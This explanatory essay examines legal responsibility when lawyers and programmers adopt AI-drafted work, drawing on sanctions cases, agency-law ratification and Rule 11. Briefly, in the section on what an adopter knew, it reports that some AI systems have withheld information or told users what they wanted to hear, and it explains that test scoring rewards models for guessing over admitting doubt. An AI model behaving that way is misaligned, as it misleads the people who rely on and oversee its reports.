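# Responsibility for AI output that a person adopts as their own

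## What does it mean to adopt an AI agent's output as your own?

Lawyers, programmers and other professionals now delegate whole pieces of work to AI software and put their own names on the result. When the work is wrong, courts usually hold the person who signed it responsible. The California Court of Appeal stated this rule in *Shayan v. Shakib* on 1 December 2025. It wrote that "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief" and can face sanctions for its inaccuracies, whether or not AI produced them.

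The lawyer, Fahim Farivar, had filed a brief with numerous invented quotations from published decisions. He denied using AI. He said he had given his staff a draft with rough paraphrases as placeholders and told them to replace each one with the real wording or delete it, but a few were left in. He also declared that he had read every cited case in full. The judges did not determine where the false quotations came from because they thought it made no difference. The court's rules required an accurate account of the law, and Farivar had not given one, whether or not he had read the cases. They ordered him to pay the court $7,500, struck the brief but allowed a corrected one, and sent their order to the State Bar, which disciplines California lawyers.

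News reports quoted the ruling's sentence about the signatory, but the panel also found separately that the violation was "unreasonable", a type of violation for which California's rules allow sanctions. Farivar had relied on staff who were not lawyers to find the quotations, which carried an obvious risk of false ones, and he had misdescribed legal authority again while defending himself. A lawyer who checked everything properly and missed one error would still have filed an inaccurate brief, but it is much less clear whether a court would call that unreasonable.

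A person adopts an AI agent's output by presenting it as their own work or decision, whether by signing, filing, publishing or merging it. Under the full-responsibility rule, this person, the adopter, answers for the output as if they had produced it unaided. The rule also exists outside the courts. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which governs contributions to the core of the Linux operating system, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution's origin. A human must review all the AI-generated code, add the line, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The rule is simple and easy to apply, but it is harder to say whether it is a good way to hold people accountable for work that software did.

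### Why an AI agent's citations can be false

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a task in several steps with little human input. It is not an agent in the legal sense, which means someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. An AI agent asked to draft a brief might search a legal database, choose authorities, write the argument and insert the citations before a lawyer reads any of it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such systems reach their goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which makes their output less predictable than that of ordinary software.

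Some of that output is fabricated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how developers train and test models. A model learns from a large body of text which strings of words are likely. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Legal citations are similar, since the parties' names don't predict the volume and page where a decision appears.

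The paper makes the argument precise by turning the model into a yes-or-no test. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is how often the yes-or-no test goes wrong. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to false statements among all the plausible ones, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are, which is usually not far after the first stage of training. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the model cannot distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, the misclassification rate is close to one half and the error rate is close to one. A related result concerns facts that appear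 only once in the training text. For example, if a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits doubt. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives this explanation for hallucination and two others. One is that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, which Xu and colleagues proved. The other is that training on human ratings encourages hallucination, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. However, the paper also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty.

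No particular false citation is inevitable. An agent connected to a case-law database can look a case up instead of guessing, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. The tool catches cases that do not exist, but not real cases cited for points they do not make, for which Hicks knows no remedy except a careful read. Hicks also reports tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These errors look like ordinary legal writing, so they are the most likely to get past a person who does check.

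### Signing is different from letting the agent act

Some AI systems act on the world directly. Porter and colleagues discuss a fictional crewless ship that collides with a crewed one while in autonomous mode. Nobody approves each of the ship's manoeuvres before it makes them. By contrast, an AI-drafted brief has no effect on a court until someone files it. When a person adopts a text as their own, their decision comes between the software and any harm, and they show others that they vouch for the text. In US federal courts, a person who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Adoption also resembles ratification, the agency-law doctrine by which a person affirms another's earlier act and is bound as if they had authorised it.

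Adoption ought to be the easy case for assigning responsibility, but how easy it is depends on how much the person decided when they signed. Suppose Ana, a lawyer, has an AI agent draft a brief with 20 citations. She signs it, and a false statement of law in it reaches the judge.

- In case A, Ana files the brief unread.
- In case B, she checks every citation with care but misses one subtly misstated holding: the case is real, and it decided something slightly different from what the brief claims.
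- In case C, her supervisor hands her the draft an hour before the deadline and tells her to sign. If she did nothing else in that hour, she would have three minutes for each citation.

The signature looks the same in all three cases, and the full-responsibility rule attributes the brief to Ana in all three.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, such as a lawyer's duty to verify citations. These duties set the standard for judging what someone did. Four other senses of responsibility, which overlap with Hart's, matter for deciding who is answerable once something has gone wrong.

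Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened. An AI agent that writes a false citation is a cause of the error, but it makes no sense to fine it or demand an apology from it. Porter and colleagues take the standard view that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents.

Answerability means owing an explanation. A minister, for example, has to explain a civil servant's mistake to parliament even if the two have never met. She may have a good explanation, but she still has to give it.

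Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism. A lawyer who suspects that some of the cases are invented, and files anyway to save an afternoon, deserves it. Porter and colleagues consider blame fair only if the person was a cause of the outcome, could have chosen otherwise (the control condition), knew of the consequences or could reasonably have foreseen them (the knowledge condition), and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care.

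Liability means being bound to pay, repair or suffer a penalty, with or without blame. An employer who chose and trained a driver carefully may still have to pay for the driver's negligent crash. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that it can fall on someone who made no causal contribution. Porter and colleagues, however, list causation as a condition of liability, which fits the employer's case poorly.

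"Full responsibility" could refer to any of the last three, and Ana's cases show how they differ. It is easy to accept that she is fully answerable in all of them, because she signed and so the judge may ask her how the error got there. Liability is partly a matter of policy, and a legal system could make signatories pay for every error for the sake of certainty. But no court or project can make someone deserve blame by adopting a rule. In case A Ana plainly deserves it. In case B it is hard to say what she should have done differently. If nobody else is at fault either, her case may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. In case C she had some control, since she could have refused to sign, but most junior employees would find it hard to refuse a supervisor an hour before a deadline.

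In a Delaware case, a court separated these senses. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local counsel, was not fined. He said that he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The facts are close to case C, except that Ana's time pressure comes from her own supervisor.

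### Full responsibility is not sole responsibility

Another ambiguity, between full and sole responsibility, does more damage in practice. If two people sign the same false affidavit, each knowing that it is false, both are fully responsible but neither is solely responsible, and neither can offer the other's signature as an excuse. Saying that Ana is fully responsible for the brief therefore leaves open whether her supervisor, her firm or the company that built the agent is responsible too. Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. Compensation is an exception because the victim's loss is a fixed sum, so whatever one person pays, the others do not have to.

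In practice, full responsibility is easily treated as sole responsibility, because the person nearest to the harm is the easiest to find and sue. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had also documented engineering failures at Uber. The driver's guilt was no reason to stop examining the company's role, but prosecutors did not charge Uber, and she alone carried criminal liability.

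### Accountability and five tests

A rule about who is responsible needs an institution to enforce it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the usual definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely providing information. An accountability regime is an arrangement that puts someone in the actor's position.

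*Shayan v. Shakib* fits the definition closely. Farivar had to justify himself to the court and produced a declaration, his research history and chat logs with his staff. The judges examined these, rejected his description of the errors as "clerical", and imposed a penalty based partly on his refusal to accept responsibility. An AI agent could not have taken his place. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to AI and concludes that a system without legal personhood cannot be the actor. It proposes treating the system's stated reasons as evidence for auditors. That may help a forum find out what happened, but a person or an organisation still has to bear the consequences.

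The full-responsibility rule does create accountability, but whether that accountability is good is a separate question, as Bovens says of accountability arrangements in general. His criteria for judging them are democratic control, limits on abuse of power, and learning. These criteria concern public bodies, and only some of them apply to a lawyer or a programmer. Five tests suit adopted AI output better, though they can conflict. For example, a harsh penalty might make errors rarer but still be unfair to Ana in case B.

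1. Does the rule identify someone? Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. A signature gives the court a name at once.

2. Is it fair to that person? Bovens finds it morally better to judge individuals by what they actually contributed than by their formal position. A rule that looks only at the signature cannot tell Ana's three cases apart, although a court choosing the penalty can.

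3. Does it make errors rarer? Here Bovens's learning criterion applies directly: the arrangement should give people feedback and a reason to improve. It can only work if they are able to find the errors they are answerable for.

4. Does it repair the harm? False citations waste the time of judges and opponents, and can damage a client's case. Farivar's $7,500 went to the court, and the panel declined to dismiss the appeal, a step that would have punished his client. In October 2026 a New York federal judge instead ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (2026).

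5. Does it reach others who could have prevented the error? In case C the supervisor set the deadline and gave the order to sign. The firm may have chosen the software, and its developer decided how the agent handles a citation that it cannot confirm. None of their names is on the brief.

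## Does the law of ratification cover AI output?

Agency law had rules for adopting someone else's act long before AI. Suppose the janitor of an apartment block rents out a flat without permission, and the owner then tells the tenant, "we'll go ahead". The owner has ratified the lease, which now binds both sides. Kleinberger (2011) teaches law students the doctrine with this example in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*. California's Supreme Court has described ratification as a person's choice to adopt "in some manner as his own" an act that someone else purportedly did on his behalf. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, still quotes that description.

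The description seems to fit Ana, who signs a brief that an AI agent drafted. If it does, the full-responsibility rule is just the existing doctrine of ratification applied to AI output, and its exceptions, such as the one for people who did not know what they were approving, should protect some adopters.

### How ratification works

US courts often take their agency law from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both must agree to the arrangement. An agent has actual authority for an act if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to her, that the principal wants it done. Ratification, covered in § 4.01, supplies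 this authority after the act.

Deborah DeMott was the Restatement's Reporter, the scholar in charge of drafting it. Her *Ratification* explains the doctrine's details as compromises between a consent principle and a fairness principle. Under the consent principle, ratification should bind the principal only to what she agreed to. The fairness principle protects the third party, who dealt with the agent and has to wait for the principal's decision. DeMott compares the principal to the holder of an option. The principal can watch the market and affirm the deal only if it has turned out well, while the third party may already have rejected other offers.

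**Assent.** A principal can affirm an act in words, or by conduct that makes sense only if she accepts the act's legal consequences. US law does not require her to tell the third party, and silence can be enough. In another of Kleinberger's examples, the janitor offers Felix a job as resident manager. The landlord hears of the offer, knows that Felix is about to leave his current job for it, and says nothing. Once Felix resigns, the landlord has ratified the offer. Keeping a benefit can also be enough, as when a landlord knows that the janitor promised a tenant lower rent for mowing the lawn and lets the tenant mow it. A landlord who did not know of the promise owes the tenant only the value of the mowing.

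In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris (2024) examines the history of the doctrine, in particular 15 Supreme Court cases, and finds three grounds for holding a principal to an agent's act: the principal, knowing the material facts, approved the act, tried to take advantage of it, or waited too long to object. It is hard to find real consent in a principal who merely waited, so Harris justifies the doctrine differently from DeMott, as part of a wider rule that principals answer for what they do through others. On this view, a court decides whether to attribute the agent's assent to the principal, who need not have personally assented.

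Where courts do look for consent, it has to concern a particular act. DeMott illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for such victims, and the insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The appeal court would not accept this without further fact-finding, because nothing in the papers the client had signed indicated that taking the fund's money meant accepting the settlement. Ana's signature is specific enough, since it is at the foot of the document it concerns. It is less clear that someone who clicks once to approve everything an AI agent did overnight has assented to any particular part of it.

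Under § 4.04, the principal must have existed when the agent acted and must have legal capacity when she ratifies. English law requires capacity at both times. Under § 4.05, ratification comes too late if the third party has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so drastically that it would be unfair to hold them to the deal. For example, if an agent sells a house without authority and it burns down the next day, the owner cannot ratify the sale and force the buyer to pay. German law lets the third party demand an answer from the principal and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal.

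Under § 4.07, a principal cannot ratify only the favorable part of a transaction. In Kleinberger's example, Rebecca sells Vladi's car without authority and adds a 90-day warranty. Vladi can accept the sale with the warranty or reject both. The rule prevents the principal from imposing on the buyer a contract that the buyer never made.

Once a principal ratifies an act, it counts as authorised from the moment the agent did it. Ratification normally also frees the agent from liability to the principal for exceeding her authority, but not if the principal ratifies only to limit a loss. For example, if an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can claim in the bankruptcy and still hold the agent liable. Under § 4.08, a person who gives the impression of having ratified may lose the right to deny it (estoppel) if someone reasonably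 relied on that impression and was harmed as a result.

### An AI agent is not an agent in law

A person can ratify only what someone else did as her agent, or while claiming to be her agent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this limit in a case about a text message. Flemming Kristensen had received an unwanted loan advertisement from AC Referral. Three payday lenders bought the names of potential customers from LeadPile, which got them from Click Media, which got them from thousands of small marketing firms, including AC Referral. Kristensen sued the lenders, LeadPile and Click Media, arguing that they had ratified the illegal texts by accepting the resulting business without looking into AC Referral's methods.

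In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), Judge Ikuta rejected the claim. AC Referral had no contract with the lenders or LeadPile and had never heard of them before the lawsuit. AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be, so they could not ratify what it did, regardless of what they gained from it.

Software fails this requirement for a more basic reason. Under § 1.04, comment e, of the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Kolt (2026), *Governing AI Agents*). DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that an agent has to be a person, which in law means someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties. A corporation qualifies, but a program has the same status as a typewriter or a fax machine. It probably makes no difference if an AI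 agent signs its emails "on behalf of Ana", because a program cannot become an agent in law by claiming to be one.

Scholars disagree about the comment. Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the drafters cited only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship that opposed their position. John Fischer had argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when a principal uses it like one. Matthew Scherer later wrote that agency law already expects agents to have discretion and sometimes to defy instructions. Anthony Bellia and others side with the Restatement. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest a continuum, with the case for applying agency law becoming stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

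However, more autonomy would not settle who the principal is. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. The Restatement allows several principals to appoint the same agent, but the company that trained Ana's model did not appoint it to write her brief and may not know the brief exists.

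Even if courts did start to treat AI agents as legal agents, ratification would fit Ana's brief poorly. The janitor had no permission to let flats, whereas Ana asked for the draft. She never authorised false statements of law, but the draft has no legal effect on anyone while it sits on her computer. No third party is waiting for her decision, so the rules that protect third parties don't apply. She can delete half of the draft and file the rest, although Vladi could not ratify only part of his sale. The brief takes effect on the day she files it, so there would be no earlier act for her to ratify.

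Ratification fits better where an AI agent acts first and a person finds out later. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a chief executive who used AI tools to run an online business and honoured the prices quoted to customers even when the software got them wrong. On Harris's account, that looks like approval. But he may have been bound to honour them anyway, because other rules can bind the user of software before anyone approves what it did.

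### Rules that bind without ratification

Legislators dealt with automated contracts around 2000. Almost every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), and Congress passed a similar federal law, E-SIGN. Both use the term "electronic agent", which UETA applies to a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". The term is misleading because, as DeMott notes, neither statute counts an electronic agent as a person. UETA's official commentary describes it as a machine and a tool of its user.

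Under § 14 of UETA, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. E-SIGN prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. If a firm's purchasing software orders 1,000 boxes of paper from a supplier's website, the contract can bind the firm even if nobody there has affirmed it. Since the firm's liability does not come from ratification, it cannot escape liability by showing that it did not know the material facts.

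These statutes concern transactions, so they do not decide who answers for a court brief. But they treat software as a tool, which is stricter on the user than agency law would be. An employer may avoid liability when an employee goes on a "frolic", the legal term for acting outside the job. DeMott holds that a program's malfunction is not comparable, even if its designer and user could not have anticipated it, and that the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty machine. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law would be least useful when an AI system escapes its user's control, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Treating AI agents as legal agents could therefore give adopters a new excuse.

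In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, which the airline then refused to give him. He took the dispute to a civil tribunal in British Columbia. According to the tribunal's summary, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this defense in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Desai and Riedl use as a warning. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Nobody at Air Canada had approved the chatbot's answer, but the airline's liability did not depend on such approval.

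If the chatbot had been a human employee, the customer could also have relied on apparent authority, which binds a principal when a third party reasonably believes that an actor has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. In Kleinberger's example, a dry cleaner forbids its counter clerk to promise next-day cleaning, but the clerk promises it to a customer anyway. The promise probably binds the shop, because the shop put the clerk at the counter and clerks usually tell customers when their clothes will be ready. A company does something similar when it puts a chatbot on its help page.

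A third party can infer only so much about a person's authority to act for a company. DeMott describes *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, in which a man with a Recovery Express email address bought scrapped rail cars with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. An email address shows some connection with a company, but not that its holder is authorized to buy rail cars for it.

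Apparent authority depends on how the principal presents the agent to third parties. Ana's case involves no such presentation, since the judge may not know that an AI agent was involved. The judge relies on the brief because a lawyer has signed it.

### What did Ana know?

Ratification therefore does not strictly apply to Ana's signature, but its treatment of ignorance is still useful. Under § 4.06, a person who ratifies an act without knowing material facts about it is bound if she knew that there were things she did not know, but not if she was unaware that she lacked that knowledge.

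Since people can avoid awareness by not asking questions, comment d adds an objective element. A court may find that a principal assumed the risk if she knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but ratified without doing so. In the Restatement's illustration, which Ikuta repeats, an agent buys a chandelier without authority. The principal knows that it came from an old building but affirms the purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring, the principal has to bear the cost.

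The test separates Ana's cases in a way that the full-responsibility rule does not.

- In case A, with the brief unread, she knows that she does not know what is in it, so § 4.06 would not release her.
- In case B, after her careful check, she lacks a material fact and believes that she has it. Section 4.06 could release her.
- In case C, if she signs in the knowledge that she has not checked the citations properly, she is aware of her ignorance and § 4.06 would not release her.

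The result in case C is harsh. DeMott describes ratification as an uncoerced expression of the principal's will, but a court is unlikely to treat a supervisor's order as coercion. Section 4.06 covers whether Ana knew she was missing material facts, and doesn't take into account how free she was to do anything about it.

Case B is more debatable. A judge might say that lawyers know AI agents invent and misstate authorities, so any lawyer who signs an AI draft knows it may contain errors she has not found, and that Ana therefore assumed the risk by using the software at all. Kristensen made a similar argument about Click Media, which, unlike the other defendants, had an agency relationship with AC Referral. Their contract allowed marketing by text message and required AC Referral to obey the law on it, and Kristensen argued that this obliged Click Media to investigate. Ikuta disagreed, because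 an agent's use of a common marketing method is not a red flag.

AI drafting is also common, but the comparison only partly helps Ana. Nothing suggested to Click Media that text marketing was usually illegal, whereas a lawyer has good reason to expect errors in an AI draft. Ana's stronger argument is that she did investigate. Comment d is aimed at principals who see a reason to investigate and don't. If knowing that any check can miss something were enough to bind a principal, § 4.06 would protect only people who thought their checks couldn't miss anything.

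She would still face estoppel. According to Kleinberger, the principal's ignorance no longer matters once a third party has learned of the affirmance and relied on it to their detriment. Opposing lawyers who spend a day answering a misstated holding have arguably done that. If so, § 4.06 would give Ana little protection against a claim for their wasted time, though more against a fine that compensates nobody. This distinction is attractive because it lets the innocent opponent recover a loss without implying that Ana deserves punishment.

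The outcome also depends on how the test is worded. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction revised in March 2025, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". It does not mention people who chose to remain ignorant. Read literally, it would release Ana even in case A, since a lawyer who has not opened the brief does not know about its false statement. That result would reward the worst conduct and is hard to reconcile with *Kristensen*, where the same court accepted that a principal can assume the risk of her own ignorance.

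Ratification also raises a problem of proof. Under the previous Restatement, a principal who had affirmed an act could avoid the consequences by showing that she had not known material facts. The current Restatement, like many courts, makes knowledge a precondition of ratification, so whoever claims that she ratified the act must prove that she knew those facts. If this rule applied to court filings, a judge or an opponent would have to establish what the lawyer knew, and the lawyer would hold most of the evidence. Under the full-responsibility rule, a court can attribute a brief to the lawyer without first deciding whether to believe a declaration like Farivar's in *Shayan v. Shakib*.

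The knowledge requirement causes fewer problems when the agent is a person, because agents have to keep their principals informed. Kolt cites § 8.11 of the Restatement, which requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to have. A human assistant who suspected that a case was invented would have to tell Ana. This duty is much harder to apply to software. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately, and some systems have withheld information or told users what they wanted to hear. Ana can ask the agent whether its citations are real, but she cannot rely on its answer as she could on that of a human assistant who would be in trouble for lying.

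### Four ways to use agency law

Scholars who doubt that agency law applies directly to AI agents disagree about its other uses. Kolt uses it, together with the economic theory of delegation, to identify problems. A principal usually knows less than the agent about how the agent did the work, and instructions are always incomplete, so the agent has to interpret them. An agent may also serve interests other than the principal's, or pass the work on to someone else. AI agents raise all of these problems, but Kolt argues that the usual remedies may not work. A bonus may not change how software pursues a goal, people struggle to monitor something that works at great speed and scale, and it is unclear how anyone could fine it. Kolt therefore wants more visibility into how these systems operate, and liability shared among the people who design, operate and use them.

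Desai and Riedl read agency law as a specification for engineers, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They accept that a user needs to limit what an agent may do, but would enforce the limits through software, using APIs (the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other), training and explanation. They think training models to behave as people want should now cover loyalty and conflicts of interest. Explanation could help a user stop an error before it happens as well as correct it afterwards. They criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties, and for proposals too general to build from. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise finds that computer scientists have given too little thought to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent.

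For a drafted brief, an explanation before the signature would be more useful than an interface that blocks certain actions. An interface can block a payment above a set limit, but it cannot tell whether a holding is subtly misstated. If the AI agent had to list every statement of law it could not confirm, Ana would have some of the material facts that § 4.06 is about. If she then ignored a warning about the misstated holding, she could no longer say that she was unaware of her ignorance. Software that gave such warnings would move some adopters from case B towards case A.

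In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because software has no intentions, the law should use objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, and should presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Desai and Riedl object that this describes software in human terms and could encourage courts to treat it as a legal person, with its own rights and liability shields. They acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin mainly care about which people should be responsible for the use of AI, and under what conditions.

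If a court applied an objective standard to the adopter, it would ask how a careful lawyer would have checked the brief. Ana would fail that test in case A and probably pass it in case B, much as she does under § 4.06. The two tests can give different results for a lawyer who checks badly but sincerely believes she has checked well. She is unaware of her ignorance, so § 4.06 might release her unless something should have prompted her to look again. An objective standard would hold her responsible without requiring the court to reconstruct her state of mind, which is a considerable advantage for a rule meant to make errors rarer.

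Daniel Gervais and John Nay, in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (2023), suggest placing AI agents inside existing legal forms such as companies. Claimants would then have a company to sue, and no legislature would have to declare the software a person. They would also build an understanding of law into AI agents, and they expect that understanding to cover most everyday situations. But in a passage that Kolt quotes, they concede that it will never handle "the edge cases that require a human court opinion". A subtly misstated holding may well be such a case, and placing the AI agent inside a company would not change the fact that Ana signed the brief.

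### Signing is the adopter's own act

It is simpler to see Ana's signature as her own act. By filing the brief, she tells the court that its account of the law is correct, and if that account is wrong, she has made a false statement. If she had copied the misstated holding from an old textbook, the court would ask whether she should have repeated it without checking. Ratification would not come up, because the textbook's author never acted for her.

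Agency law allows for this view. Under § 3.04 of the Restatement, if the law does not allow a person to delegate an act, an agent's performance of it does not count as the principal's. A lawyer's certification that she has made a reasonable inquiry is plausibly such an act. An AI agent can generate the words of the certification, but it cannot give the court Ana's assurance. If no one else can give that assurance for her, she has nothing to ratify. This also explains why the judges in *Shayan v. Shakib* could leave open where the false quotations came from.

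Filing the brief is Ana's own act, even if she wrote none of it. One objection is that AI, unlike a typewriter, chooses authorities and writes arguments, so calling the brief her own work seems a fiction. That fiction comes from the second half of the full-responsibility rule, under which she answers for the brief as if she had produced it unaided.

That addition matters when a court judges Ana's conduct. A lawyer who writes every sentence herself and describes a case that does not exist has almost certainly lied or failed to look the case up. If the sentence came from a draft she adopted, the court can infer only that she missed the error, and it needs to know how she checked the draft before it can tell whether she was careless. So a court can treat the statement as Ana's without assuming she had the state of mind of someone who wrote it.

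Calling the filing her own act also does not settle what her duty is. If she guarantees by signing that the brief is accurate, she breaks that guarantee in both case A and case B. If she promises only a reasonable inquiry, she may have kept her promise in case B. Which one applies depends on the duties that courts attach to a lawyer's signature, and those duties do not come from agency law.

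## What do courts require of lawyers who file AI-written work?

Agency law doesn't settle whether Ana, by signing a brief, guarantees that it is accurate or only promises that she has checked it with reasonable care. In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 settles the question. The rule took most of its present form in 1993, and judges have applied it to fabricated citations without a new rule about AI.

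### What a signature certifies

Under *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer must sign every pleading and motion in their own name. Anyone who presents a paper to the court, whether by signing it, filing it or arguing for it later, certifies that:

- it has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous case for changing the law;
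- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are marked as likely to have it after further investigation;
- its denials of the other side's factual claims are justified.

The person certifies the filing only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", which they must have formed after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". So Ana certifies that she looked into her brief properly and believes it, but she does not guarantee that every sentence in it is true.

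Judges use an objective standard to decide whether a lawyer looked into a filing properly before signing it. The rule originally tested the lawyer's good faith. In 1983 the committee responsible for the rule adopted a stricter test of reasonableness, and ten years later it explained that it wanted to eliminate any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for frivolous arguments. A lawyer who sincerely trusts an AI agent's citations and looks none of them up breaks the rule. But the committee also told judges to avoid hindsight and ask what it was reasonable to believe on the day of filing, given how much time the signer had, whether the view of the law was plausible, and whether the signer depended on another lawyer.

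For a while, a signature under the rule also certified that the signer had read the paper. The committee deleted that requirement in 1993 as unnecessary, reasoning that nobody could meet the other obligations without reading what they filed.

A fabricated citation makes a breach easy to infer. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a brief filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery contained invented cases and quotations, which the other side reported five days later. LexBlog's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the court considered the use of AI "not inherently problematic", but the lawyers acknowledged that they had not verified the output. The court held that invented legal propositions raise an inference that the lawyers violated Delaware's version of Rule 11, and that the lawyers must show why they should not be sanctioned. This inference is sensible because a search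 for a nonexistent case will fail, so if the case is still in the brief, probably nobody searched for it.

### Twenty-one days to correct a mistake

An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the lawyer and then wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. The committee added this "safe harbour" because lawyers had sometimes kept doubtful claims for fear that dropping them would look like an admission.

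A judge can also act without a motion, by ordering the lawyer to show cause why there was no breach of Rule 11. This route has no safe harbour, so a prompt correction may reduce the penalty but does not rule one out. On an opponent's motion, the judge can make the lawyer pay the opponent's legal fees resulting from the breach if deterrence requires it, but any payment ordered on the judge's own initiative goes to the court. In both cases, the sanction must not exceed what will deter the lawyer and others in a similar position, so any repair of the harm is incidental.

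Federal appeals courts disagree about whether judges must find bad faith before they sanction a lawyer on their own initiative. The committee had explained the lack of a safe harbour in these cases by predicting that judges would ordinarily impose such sanctions only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". In *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, concluded that a lawyer who had no chance to withdraw a paper should face these sanctions only for subjective bad faith. The First Circuit rejected this requirement in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005).

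The First Circuit's reading fits the text better. Rule 11 sets one standard of inquiry regardless of who raises the breach, and in 1983 the committee had deleted wilfulness as a precondition for discipline. The committee's remark about contempt describes when it expected judges to act. The Second Circuit was right to worry about lawyers who would have corrected an honest mistake if told of it, but a judge can address that concern by reducing the penalty.

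The dispute could decide whether Rule 11 applies at all to a lawyer who was careless with an AI draft but honest about it afterwards. It mattered less in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made fabricated citations widely known. Roberto Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without checking the cases. When Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find several of the cases, the two men stood by the brief. Judge Kevin Castel then ordered them to file copies of the decisions, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented.

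Because Castel was imposing sanctions on his own initiative, he had to find that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He found that, after the warning, Schwartz and LoDuca had consciously avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements to the court. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth when Avianca first raised the problem.

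### The signer and the firm

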